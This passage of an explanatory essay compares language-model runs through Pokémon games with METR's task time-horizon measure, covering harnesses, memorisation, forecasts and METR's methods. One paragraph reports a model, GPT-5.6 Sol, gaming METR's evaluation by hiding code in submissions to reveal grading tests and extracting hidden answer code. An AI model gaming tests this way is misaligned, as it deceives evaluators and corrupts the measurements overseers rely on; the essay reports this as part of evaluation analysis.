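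These gains look identical on a milestone chart, but only better use of knowledge should carry over to other tasks. Karten and colleagues defend Pokémon as a test by arguing that turning facts about the game into thousands of good decisions is very different from recalling the answer to an exam question. Their results partly support this, since models that had surely read the walkthroughs got almost nowhere without a harness. Memorised knowledge can't win the game by itself, but it can save a capable agent a lot of searching.

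### Tests on unfamiliar games

One way to separate memory from skill is to alter the map. If Viridian City were no longer north of the hero's home, a memorized walkthrough would mislead the model, and it would have to rely on the screen. The blogger plans such a test with Fable 5 and the same harness. *GameBoyWorlds* compared Red with the fan-made Brown for a similar purpose, but the comparison was very short.

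*SpeedrunBench* pairs Pokémon with Tuxemon, a little-known open-source game of the same kind. Each model received a complete list of button presses that already reached the first gym and had 200 turns to edit it into a faster one, rather than playing from the screen. Ten models attempted both games. On Pokémon, every model found a faster list, but none improved on the original by more than 1%. On Tuxemon, GLM 5.3 improved on the original by 6.9% and Grok 4.6 by 5.9%, while four models never submitted a list that still reached the gym.

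The models' rankings in the two games had a correlation of −0.18. Fujinuma and colleagues infer that results on a popular game don't predict performance on an unfamiliar one, but that conclusion is too strong for the data. With only ten models, a true correlation of 0.3 would produce a figure this low about one time in ten, and because every improvement on Pokémon is below 1%, the models' order there may be mostly chance. The four failures on Tuxemon are more suggestive, because the same models could edit the Pokémon list without breaking it. But the original lists also differed, so the Tuxemon one may just have been easier to break.

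Another approach uses a newer game and shorter tasks. *Mastering PokeGym* (2026) describes 114 tasks in Pokémon Legends: Z-A, a three-dimensional game from 2025. There is far less text to memorise about this game than about Red. Each task starts from a saved position and ends when the agent succeeds or reaches the task's step limit, which is at most 360. A tester can repeat such tasks many times and report a success rate, which is impractical with a playthrough that lasts weeks. However, tasks this short can't test whether an agent recovers from a wrong belief after several days.

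### Players that are not language models

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program starts by pressing buttons more or less at random, receives rewards for certain results, and gradually shifts towards the presses that earned them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains why Pokémon Red is difficult for this method. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it wins a badge, and the algorithm then has to work out which of them helped. Walking out of town, for example, brings no immediate reward, although the badge depends on it.

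Pleines and colleagues dealt with this by adding small rewards along the way. Their network had about two million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. Its inputs were a shrunken greyscale image of the screen, a map of squares already visited, its team's health and levels, and the events completed. It received 2 points for an event such as winning a trainer battle and 0.005 for each new square, so one such event was worth as much as 400 new squares. It also received points for healing and gaining levels.

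In the standard version, the network started after the parcel errand with Squirtle, which is strong against Brock. It beat Brock and reached Mt. Moon in 97% of attempts, but beat Misty in only 27%. Changes to the rewards had large effects. The network reached no milestones without the reward for visiting new squares, and when that reward was ten times larger, it explored constantly and rarely beat Brock. When it started with Bulbasaur, it beat Brock 94% of the time but never reached Cerulean City, because it had found a way to keep collecting the reward for healing.

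A network that beats Brock 97 times in 100 would rank well above the o3 in *Research Notes* on a milestone chart, but it was trained repeatedly on this one stretch of one game, while o3 was trying to play it for the first time. The network can't follow a written instruction, and what it learned about Kanto's roads would not get it across Route 29 in Crystal.

Even in Red, the method remains fragile. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents often get stuck repeating actions or opening menus. Their system adds safeguards against both, and its goals are to leave the house, reach the tall grass and win the first battle with the rival. Karten and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with finishing Red, but the paper they cite, by Pleines and colleagues, covers only the first fifth of the game.

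A different kind of system, TypeSafe AI's decision model Jev, beat the Champion in Pokémon Red on 23 September 2026 after less than a week of play, according to its developer's account in Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*. The faster of Gemini 2.5 Pro's two runs of Pokémon Blue took almost 17 days. Jev receives a list of options with some facts about each, and returns a choice and a level of confidence. It doesn't read the screen or write text.

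The harness therefore had to select which options were worth offering, and most of the work went into this. The developer, Andrew Boyd, had Claude Opus 5 watch the game log and revise the options whenever Jev got stuck. The record of changes has 474 entries, most of which pair a failure with a fix. Jev walked into a closed entrance at the Elite Four 53 times and crossed one ladder in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes. Opus 5 also cut the text that Jev received by about two-thirds and replaced numbers with words. Useful tips from viewers went into the options too.

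Opus 5, Boyd and the viewers did much of what a language model has to do for itself in a thin harness, such as noticing a loop and finding another approach. The run shows they and Jev together can finish Red, and it may show something about Opus 5's skill at diagnosing failures. It gives little reason to think Jev is a better general agent than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Jev finished in less than half the time.

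Another developer, Christian Mathiesen, gave Jev more to do in his first version. Jev chose the buttons directly and "never left Pallet Town", the first town in the game. He then built a harness that reads the game's memory and lists the legal options for Jev to pick from. Tom's Hardware gives his estimate of the running cost as $1 to $1.70 a day, so a low running cost doesn't show that a model plays well either.

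## How the public has used game milestones

People outside the labs have concluded from the same few runs that a product is excellent, that AI agents are hopeless, that progress is steady, and that human-level AI is near or far off. Each conclusion depends on a premise linking performance in the game to something outside it, and few of these people defended their premise.

### A finished game as publicity

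When Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, shared a clip of the victory on X. He also praised a Gemini win on stage at the company's I/O conference, according to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*, a Wall Street Journal article from January 2026. The implied premise is that a model that can finish the game will be good at other long tasks, but the article reports no argument from Pichai for it.

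TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* treated Gemini's finish as a sign that models are getting better at extended strategy. The game requires long-term strategy and adapting to surprises, and the article said Gemini finished it "with minimal nudging." But a single finish can't show improvement unless an earlier model has tried the same thing under the same conditions. "Minimal nudging" also understates the help Gemini got, given how much Zhang added to the harness during the run.

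People who had to settle bets on the game were stricter. In Manifold's *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?*, the market's creator ruled that this run did not count because the boulder helper targeted one particular obstacle and was added mid-run.

Finished games still make good publicity. In September 2026, a Tom's Hardware headline contrasted Jev's finish in under a week with chatbots that had "stalled for months". According to the same headline, Claude Opus 5 coached Jev through its dead ends, which makes the contrast much less impressive.

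### Slow play as evidence of weakness

Journalists who watched Claude struggle with Pokémon in 2025 took it as evidence of AI's limits. Landymore, in *One of the World's Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck*, pointed out that children have beaten the game for generations and concluded that the technology "still has a long way to go to be 'agentic'". In *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month*, Tom's Guide gave beating a game nearly 30 years old as an example of what AI can't do.

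Both rely on the premise that whatever is easy for a child should be easy for a capable agent. Landymore doesn't defend this premise, and his own article gives a reason to doubt it. He quotes Hershey as saying that Claude is bad at understanding what is on the screen and might do better in a more realistic-looking game. An agent that walks into walls because it can't see them may still be a decent planner. Claude also had real trouble with planning and memory, so the verdict was fair for the time, but getting stuck was poor evidence of which ability was missing.

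Bradshaw made the case more carefully. In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, he rated Claude's play as worse than a six-year-old's and noted that Anthropic's chart did not show how much each action involved. Each was a full analysis of the situation, often several paragraphs long, and 10,000 of them took Claude about 40 hours. At that rate, the charted run to three badges took about 140 hours. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, he wrote that he would not be impressed until models stopped needing tens of thousands of "mostly wasted, confused thinking steps" for moderate progress. He joked in a footnote about moving the goalposts, but a standard based on pace is more informative than one based on finishing. Opus 4.5 won eight badges but would still fail the pace standard.

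After Gemini finished the game, complaints turned to its speed. GamesRadar's *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was* suggested that pressing buttons at random could win the game in less than the 813 hours Gemini took. This is almost certainly wrong, because the small network that Pleines and colleagues trained reached no milestones when they removed its reward for exploring.

The complaint was reasonable in 2025 but is much weaker now. The forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* estimates that an average person needs about 26 hours for Red and 30 for FireRed. The table also uses the Red figure for Blue.

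| Run | Harness | Hours | Multiple of an average person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run | Heavy | 813 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run | Heavy | 406.5 | 16 |
| OpenAI's o3, Red, 2025 | Heavy | 388 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red, 2026 | Light | 325 | 12.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, FireRed | Heavy | About 51 | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed, 2026 | Screenshots only | Just over 50 | 1.7 |

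Hours also depend on how fast a company's servers respond, and the sharp drop at the end coincides with a change of game. According to the thread, there is also a suspicion that Fable 5's training data included earlier runs, but too little evidence to decide. Still, anyone who argued in 2025 that agents were weak because they were far slower than a child must now accept that the gap has nearly closed.

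### From a series of runs to a forecast

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, charted how far successive Claude versions got in the game. Reading a trend from such a chart assumes that each run measures the same ability in the same way, but the changes to the harness undermine that assumption. A long-time viewer reprinted the chart in an account of Opus 4.7 finishing the game, without defending the assumption.

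Even with a constant harness, the badge counts would have been hard to extrapolate. In February 2025, one new model had gained three badges, which suggested that two more models might win the other five. By October, several later versions had failed to win a fourth badge, and the same extrapolation would have suggested no further progress. Opus 4.5 then won five more badges in a single run.

Forecasts made at the time show how well people could predict the next milestone from the previous ones. The main question was *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) on Metaculus, a forecasting site where users assign probabilities to possible dates. Betting odds come from Manifold's *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* and from the page about the Opus 4 run. Planned Obsolescence published a personal forecast.

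| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude finishes its first Pokémon game | Median of 13 July 2025, in an early copy of the Metaculus question | May 2026 |
| The same event | After 31 December 2025, in copies from August and October 2025 on Metaculus | May 2026 |
| Another language model finishes Red first | 41% in April 2025 on Manifold | o3 did, by June 2025 |
| Opus 4 wins a fourth badge | 73% in July 2025 on Manifold | It did not |
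| An AI plays Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026 | 80% in January 2026, by the author of Planned Obsolescence | The author considered it achieved by August |

The early Metaculus forecast was about ten months too soon. Forecasters put half of the probability between 12 June and 4 September 2025 and only 4.9% after the end of the year. There were only five forecasters, so this was a weak test of crowd forecasting. By August the estimate had correctly moved past the end of the year, but the question covered only 2025, so forecasters could not use it to show how much longer they expected Claude to need.

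A participant later described the first forecast as a clear overestimate of Claude's speed, and took some of the blame because they had regularly shared progress reports and impressions with the other forecasters. The question's history supports this criticism. The participant also claimed that the community did very well on a new question for 2026, saying that since February it had mostly expected May or June. Claude finished in May, so the forecast was good if the participant remembers it correctly, but that recollection is weaker evidence than the dated copies of the first question.

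Both forecasts looked about four months ahead, but the second was much easier. In March 2025, Claude had at most three badges and most of the game left, including several choke points it had never seen. By February 2026, it had all eight badges and only had to get through Victory Road and beat the League. Forecasters still had to guess when a better model would arrive, but they knew exactly what was stopping the current one. Their success shows that detailed knowledge of a run can help with a short forecast, not that badge counts can predict how fast models will improve.

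The Manifold odds also depended on more than Claude's ability. All open bets on the Opus 4 run would fail when Hershey reset the game, so a bettor had to guess when he would switch models. Between July and early August, the odds of a fourth badge fell from 73% to 37%. The later odds weren't very consistent, since bettors gave Claude only a 24% chance of entering Erika's Gym, the usual place to win that badge. The market on rival models depended on harnesses too. The rules allowed elaborate custom harnesses like Gemini's, and o3 finished Red with one, so a bettor who knew which model was smartest could still have lost.

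### From play to dates for human-level AI

Some people have also used the game to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, might arrive. In February 2025, The Information asked Penn and Hershey whether an AI finishing the game would be a sign that AGI was here. Penn laughed and answered that "we'd be a lot closer", while Hershey said it would make him question some things. Neither explained why finishing would mean so much. Hershey later said that a small set of extra skills might be enough to finish the game, which is a better guide to what finishing it would mean.

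A commenter on *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compared the agents to a small child who was "growing up by more than one year, every year", and added, "AGI 2030 maybe?" The commenter reasoned that performance in games might reveal the models' true ability as agents if companies were not training them on video games. But the date doesn't follow from the stated rate. A six-year-old who matured by one year per year from 2025 would be 11 in 2030, and would have to mature 2.4 years per year to reach 18 by then. Pokémon badges also don't correspond to human ages. The commenter later noted that poor vision explained much of the bad play and, after a further thought about safety, asked readers not to take the argument too seriously.

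A few weeks later, another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same game. Opus 4 had won no more badges than 3.7 Sonnet, and this person wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* that the result fitted a "longer timelines hypothesis". They expected more information from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Others in the thread offered a narrower explanation, that Claude's vision had improved little. Its score on MMMU, a test that includes reasoning about images, had risen 4.6 percentage points with 3.7 Sonnet but only 1.5 with Opus 4. If vision was the bottleneck, the lack of new badges gave little reason to expect agents in general to improve slowly. Opus 4.5 got past the obstacle before the end of the year, so anyone who had lengthened their timelines because of Opus 4 would have had reason to shorten them again.

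Another comment in the thread cited the harness to argue that developers would always make AI agents work by removing one narrow obstacle at a time, as Zhang had done for Gemini. The commenter thought the resulting skills would be specific to each goal, so AI would probably not develop the general agency that makes it dangerous. Companies do patch their commercial agents this way. But later models needed fewer patches for Pokémon, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote some of its own tools, so the game is now evidence against the main premise that developers will always have to remove obstacles one by one.

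The January forecast in Planned Obsolescence is easier to defend because it values games as a way to measure in-context learning, an agent's ability to try things out and improve during several hours of play. The post argues that the fairest way to compare a model with a person is by the computation each needs to reach the same performance. It estimates that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a leading model about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and concludes that Claude learns the game significantly more efficiently.

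On those figures, a child who plays for 30 hours uses as much computation as a model that processes 270 million tokens. Fable 5 may have used fewer, but Anthropic has not published its total. Gemini 3 Pro used 1.88 billion in the Crystal race, although that game is longer. Memorised knowledge is a bigger problem, because a model that has read walkthroughs has less to learn during play. The author recognised this in a harder forecast, choosing Slay the Spire 2 partly because there was probably more to memorise about the first game. The author still counted the FireRed finish.

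Across games, mathematics and other fields, models reached the chosen milestones roughly 30% to 50% faster than expected. The author still sees no need to automatically raise the probability of far more extreme developments, because tasks that are easy to specify for a forecast also tend to be easier for AI. The same caution applies to Pokémon, whose rules define winning and preserve the player's progress.

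In NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, researchers defend a different link between games and general intelligence. They argue that a system that can't handle an unfamiliar game, which is simple and controlled, is unlikely to cope with the real world. Their proposed test is to learn a game the system has never seen in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. Pokémon Red can't provide that test for a model that knows its plot. Even passing the test would not establish general intelligence, because the researchers argue only that failure in games predicts failure in the real world.

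### Why this game, and what people learn by watching

Other games avoid some of these problems, but none has attracted a comparable audience. Mint reports hundreds of thousands of comments across the Claude, Gemini and GPT streams. OpenAI employees showed the GPT stream on an office television for a time, and Anthropic often takes a Pokémon booth to conferences. One long-time viewer doubted that any other game could draw a thousand people late on a Friday night. Nostalgia and the 2025 race between famous models helped attract viewers.

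People also have better reasons for their interest. Graham Neubig, a language-technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that ordinary tests consist of separate questions, whereas Pokémon tracks a model's decisions towards a goal over a long period. That is closer to the work people now want from agents. Hershey added that the game is much less constrained than Pong and other games researchers had used before.

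Familiarity with Pokémon also helps people interpret its milestones. A note on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes how observers who don't know how hard a task is may infer its difficulty from how well the model does. Someone who played Pokémon as a child already knows that leaving the bedroom is easy and Victory Road is hard. But they know what is hard for people, and a model that sees badly can struggle with a staircase.

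Viewers mainly learn how a model fails. A score would show that Opus 4.5 took too long in the Team Rocket Hideout, but viewers noticed that the model tended to see what it expected when it thought its goal was close, and that this habit had faded by Opus 4.7. A developer can use that observation, for instance by having the model check its surroundings again before acting near a goal.

Hershey used the game in much the same way, to find out how each new model works. With 3.7 Sonnet, he told Engadget, "you could squint and see signs of life". He noticed that Opus 4's better memory had a side effect. In chat messages quoted in *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, he said the model was so aware of having spent 100 steps on a problem that it became "more distressed", and he had to convince it that nothing was wrong. He also thought a single notes file was much better than letting a model create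 many, which had usually hurt 3.7 Sonnet.

Hershey told Mint that building Claude's memory system and the rest of the harness taught him how to make agents work better, and that he often shares this advice with Anthropic's customers. He also called the game a great way to evaluate a model "in a quantitative way". But each model had only one run and the harness changed, so his numbers are less convincing than his observations about how Claude plays.

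Watching a run doesn't always show why the model failed. Viewers still dispute whether Opus 4.6 failed to see the switches in Victory Road or saw them and ignored them. A tester could investigate by giving the model several screenshots of the cave and asking it to point out the switch in each.

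## How task time horizons are measured

One commenter disappointed by Opus 4's badge count in 2025 expected to learn more from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI agents can do. METR's time horizon is the best-known formal measure of their progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, that the model should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it from the model's successes and failures on many tasks. Because the result is a single length of time, the same scale can cover both GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and the agents of 2026.

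### From tasks to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. One of them, a nine-minute task, requires the agent to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench.

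METR then timed people on the tasks. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asked them to work as fast as they could. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, since the slowest people are the most likely to give up. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no measured time.

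Each model then attempted each task about eight times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new estimates, the usual number is now six attempts. Software scores every attempt as a pass or fail. METR chooses a harness for each model after testing the model on a small set of practice tasks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

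probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and METR fits h and β for each model. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of t, so going from 10 minutes to 20 matters as much as going from 5 hours to 10. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so one kind of problem can't dominate the result.

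Suppose a model passes a 20-minute task in six of eight attempts and a three-hour task in two of eight. Its odds of success are 3 to 1 on the first task and 1 to 3 on the second. In the formula, the odds are (h / t)^β. The curve that fits both results has h = 60 minutes and β = 1, because 60/20 is 3 and 60/180 is 1/3. The model's 50% horizon is therefore one hour, although it never tried a one-hour task. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which this model reaches on 15-minute tasks, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

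In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β were 0.5, the same one-hour horizon would mean an 80% horizon of less than four minutes. The gap can be large in practice too. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't show whether a model is reliable. He is right that a 50% horizon of five hours is not a good reason to give a model five-hour jobs. But Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80% success (204 days) as at 50% (207 days), so the choice of threshold affects the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate. Many jobs require reliability far above 80%, and METR would need many more short tasks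 to measure a 99% horizon.

### Human time, not running time

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take a human professional. METR (2026) stressed that it is not how long an AI can work independently. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, and METR doesn't use the agent's time in the measure. A model with a 12-hour horizon has solved tasks that would take a professional about 12 hours, perhaps in only two or three. The 24 hours that Opus 4 could reportedly play Pokémon are therefore not a time horizon.

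A long task also has to be more than a set of separate short ones. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ widely in difficulty for the model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, another third on no attempt, and the rest on some attempts. So the time a task takes a person is a rough guide to how difficult it will be for a model.

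METR measures how long tasks take the people it hires, who are skilled but new to the project. When it tested repairs to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for a maintainer, who might do the same work in 7 to 24 minutes.

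### The estimates so far

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first four rows below come from that update. The Opus 4.6 estimate comes from a later post on METR's modelling assumptions (METR, 2026), and its interval comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last row describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that preceded Fable 5. Its figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from a news report on METR's evaluation.

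| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours | After |
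| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | After |

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalised steep slopes when fitting curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction removed this penalty, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it would be 256 minutes, and the increase to Opus 4.6 would be 2.8-fold instead of the 2.2-fold in the table.

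The intervals for neighbouring models overlap, but which model is better is more certain than the overlap suggests, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and all the models attempted largely the same ones. An unusually easy set would raise every horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single estimate. The size of the jump from one model to the next is much less certain. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, warned about the Opus 4.6 figure: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

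METR doesn't measure every model, and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. It added Google's Gemini 3 Pro to its chart in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, and Mythos Preview in May. After the May addition, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a published horizon.

The harness also affects these estimates, though not by much in the cases METR checked. When METR moved from its own testing software to a more widely used system, its estimates on the original tasks rose from 56 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fell from 94 to 78 minutes for OpenAI's o3. On the enlarged task suite, the two systems gave nearly identical results for both models.

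Kwa and colleagues also looked at how models failed. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked in 12 of its 31 failed attempts, while o1, a later OpenAI model, did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. These counts aren't directly comparable because o1's failures came from harder tasks, but they suggest that part of the growth in horizons came from recovering better after mistakes.

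### Why the doubling times differ

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's January 2026 update gives several figures, depending on the tasks and the first year it includes:

| Task suite | From 2019 | From 2023 | From 2024 |
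|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | 196 days, using original estimates for the oldest models | 131 days | 89 days |

These differences compound over time. In a year, a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of 3.6, while one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of 17.

Most of the difference in doubling times comes from the trend's start date. On the original tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by 87 days. Switching to the new suite shortens it by another 20 days. For the trend from 2023, the switch shortens it by 34 days, because the new estimates are 35% and 57% lower for two versions of GPT-4 and 55% and 11% higher for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. All the figures in the table predate the March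 correction, which would lengthen the recent doubling times somewhat because it lowered the newest models' estimates most.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of computing spending. This is plausible because a company can quickly expand a kind of training that starts as a small part of its budget, but can't do so indefinitely.

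The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, according to press accounts of METR's latest update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reports in The Information that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. At that rate, horizons would reach a work month in the first half of 2027. Kwa and colleagues had projected from their slower trend that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

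### The upper end of the scale

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimate for Mythos Preview is therefore better read as a lower limit.

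Near this limit, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks. When METR counted all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, but its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell because the failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

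A few tasks can affect an estimate even more. METR keeps about 85% of the suite private so that models can't train on it. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, 40% less than on the full suite. Most models' estimates change by only 5% to 10%. If Opus 4.5's estimate changes as little, Opus 4.6's horizon on the private tasks is about 1.3 times as long as Opus 4.5's, compared with 2.2 times on the full suite. Most of the difference comes from four public RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate and attributes the difference to the small number of long tasks.

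The lengths of those tasks are also uncertain. Only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more have lengths based on how long people took to do them, and the rest rely on estimates. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed as 16 hours might take four. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones that someone overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction for this error lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

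Cheating has an even larger effect. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon is 11 hours if such attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The upper figure is far longer than any task in the suite, so it comes almost entirely from extending the curve.

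### Work outside the suite

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and because they are self-contained, they leave out much of ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that the tasks don't involve working with other agents and seldom penalize mistakes. He also considers the group of people METR timed too small and unrepresentative. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

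Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the set. This is some evidence that the trend isn't limited to very tidy problems, though even the messier tasks had automatic scoring.

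METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons for other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It uses existing benchmarks, many of which have less reliable data than METR's own suite. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore have a horizon of 12 hours for software and a few minutes for another job, even if both doubled at the same rate.

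Reports from AI companies suggest that even on the companies' own research, time horizons are much shorter than general capability scores would predict. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from internal data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from a general capability index onto METR's scale are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Much of this gap may exist because company staff know the work better than METR's contractors do. If staff are 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors, a gap of roughly two- to eightfold remains.

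A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. Four months is a short period, and researchers may give their agents harder work as the agents improve. But if the difference persists, a doubling time measured on tidy tasks will overstate how fast agents are improving at actual research.

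METR addressed some of these problems in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easier to apply where a program can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics, so horizons based on such tasks may grow faster than a model's judgment.

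## Milestone counts set against time horizons

People cite both badge counts and METR's time horizon as evidence that AI agents are getting better at long tasks. METR estimates a horizon from a model's successes and failures on many separate tasks, whereas a milestone count records how far one model got through one game. They differ on almost every property that matters in a measurement:

| Property | Milestones in a Pokémon run | METR's time horizon |
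|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One game | 228 tasks in about 80 families |
| Trials per model | Usually one | Six per task, about 1,000 in all |
| Conditions | Harness often changes between models, sometimes during a run | Same tasks for all, with limits on tokens and time; harness chosen for each model beforehand |
| Human baseline | Players' reported times for the whole game | Timed professionals for most tasks, estimates for most of the longest |
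| Error bars | None | A 95% interval, often a factor of two each way |
| Protection against memorised knowledge | Almost none in Red, Blue or FireRed | About 85% of tasks are private |
| Ceiling | The end of the game | About 16 hours |
| Cost of testing a model | Weeks or months of play; $65 to the first badge in one outside test | One to two weeks or more, once the tasks and human times exist |

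The number of tasks matters because a game's milestones are not independent trials. Five Claude models in a row failed to win a fourth badge, so nobody knows how they would have handled the Safari Zone. On METR's suite, a model that fails one four-hour task still attempts the others.

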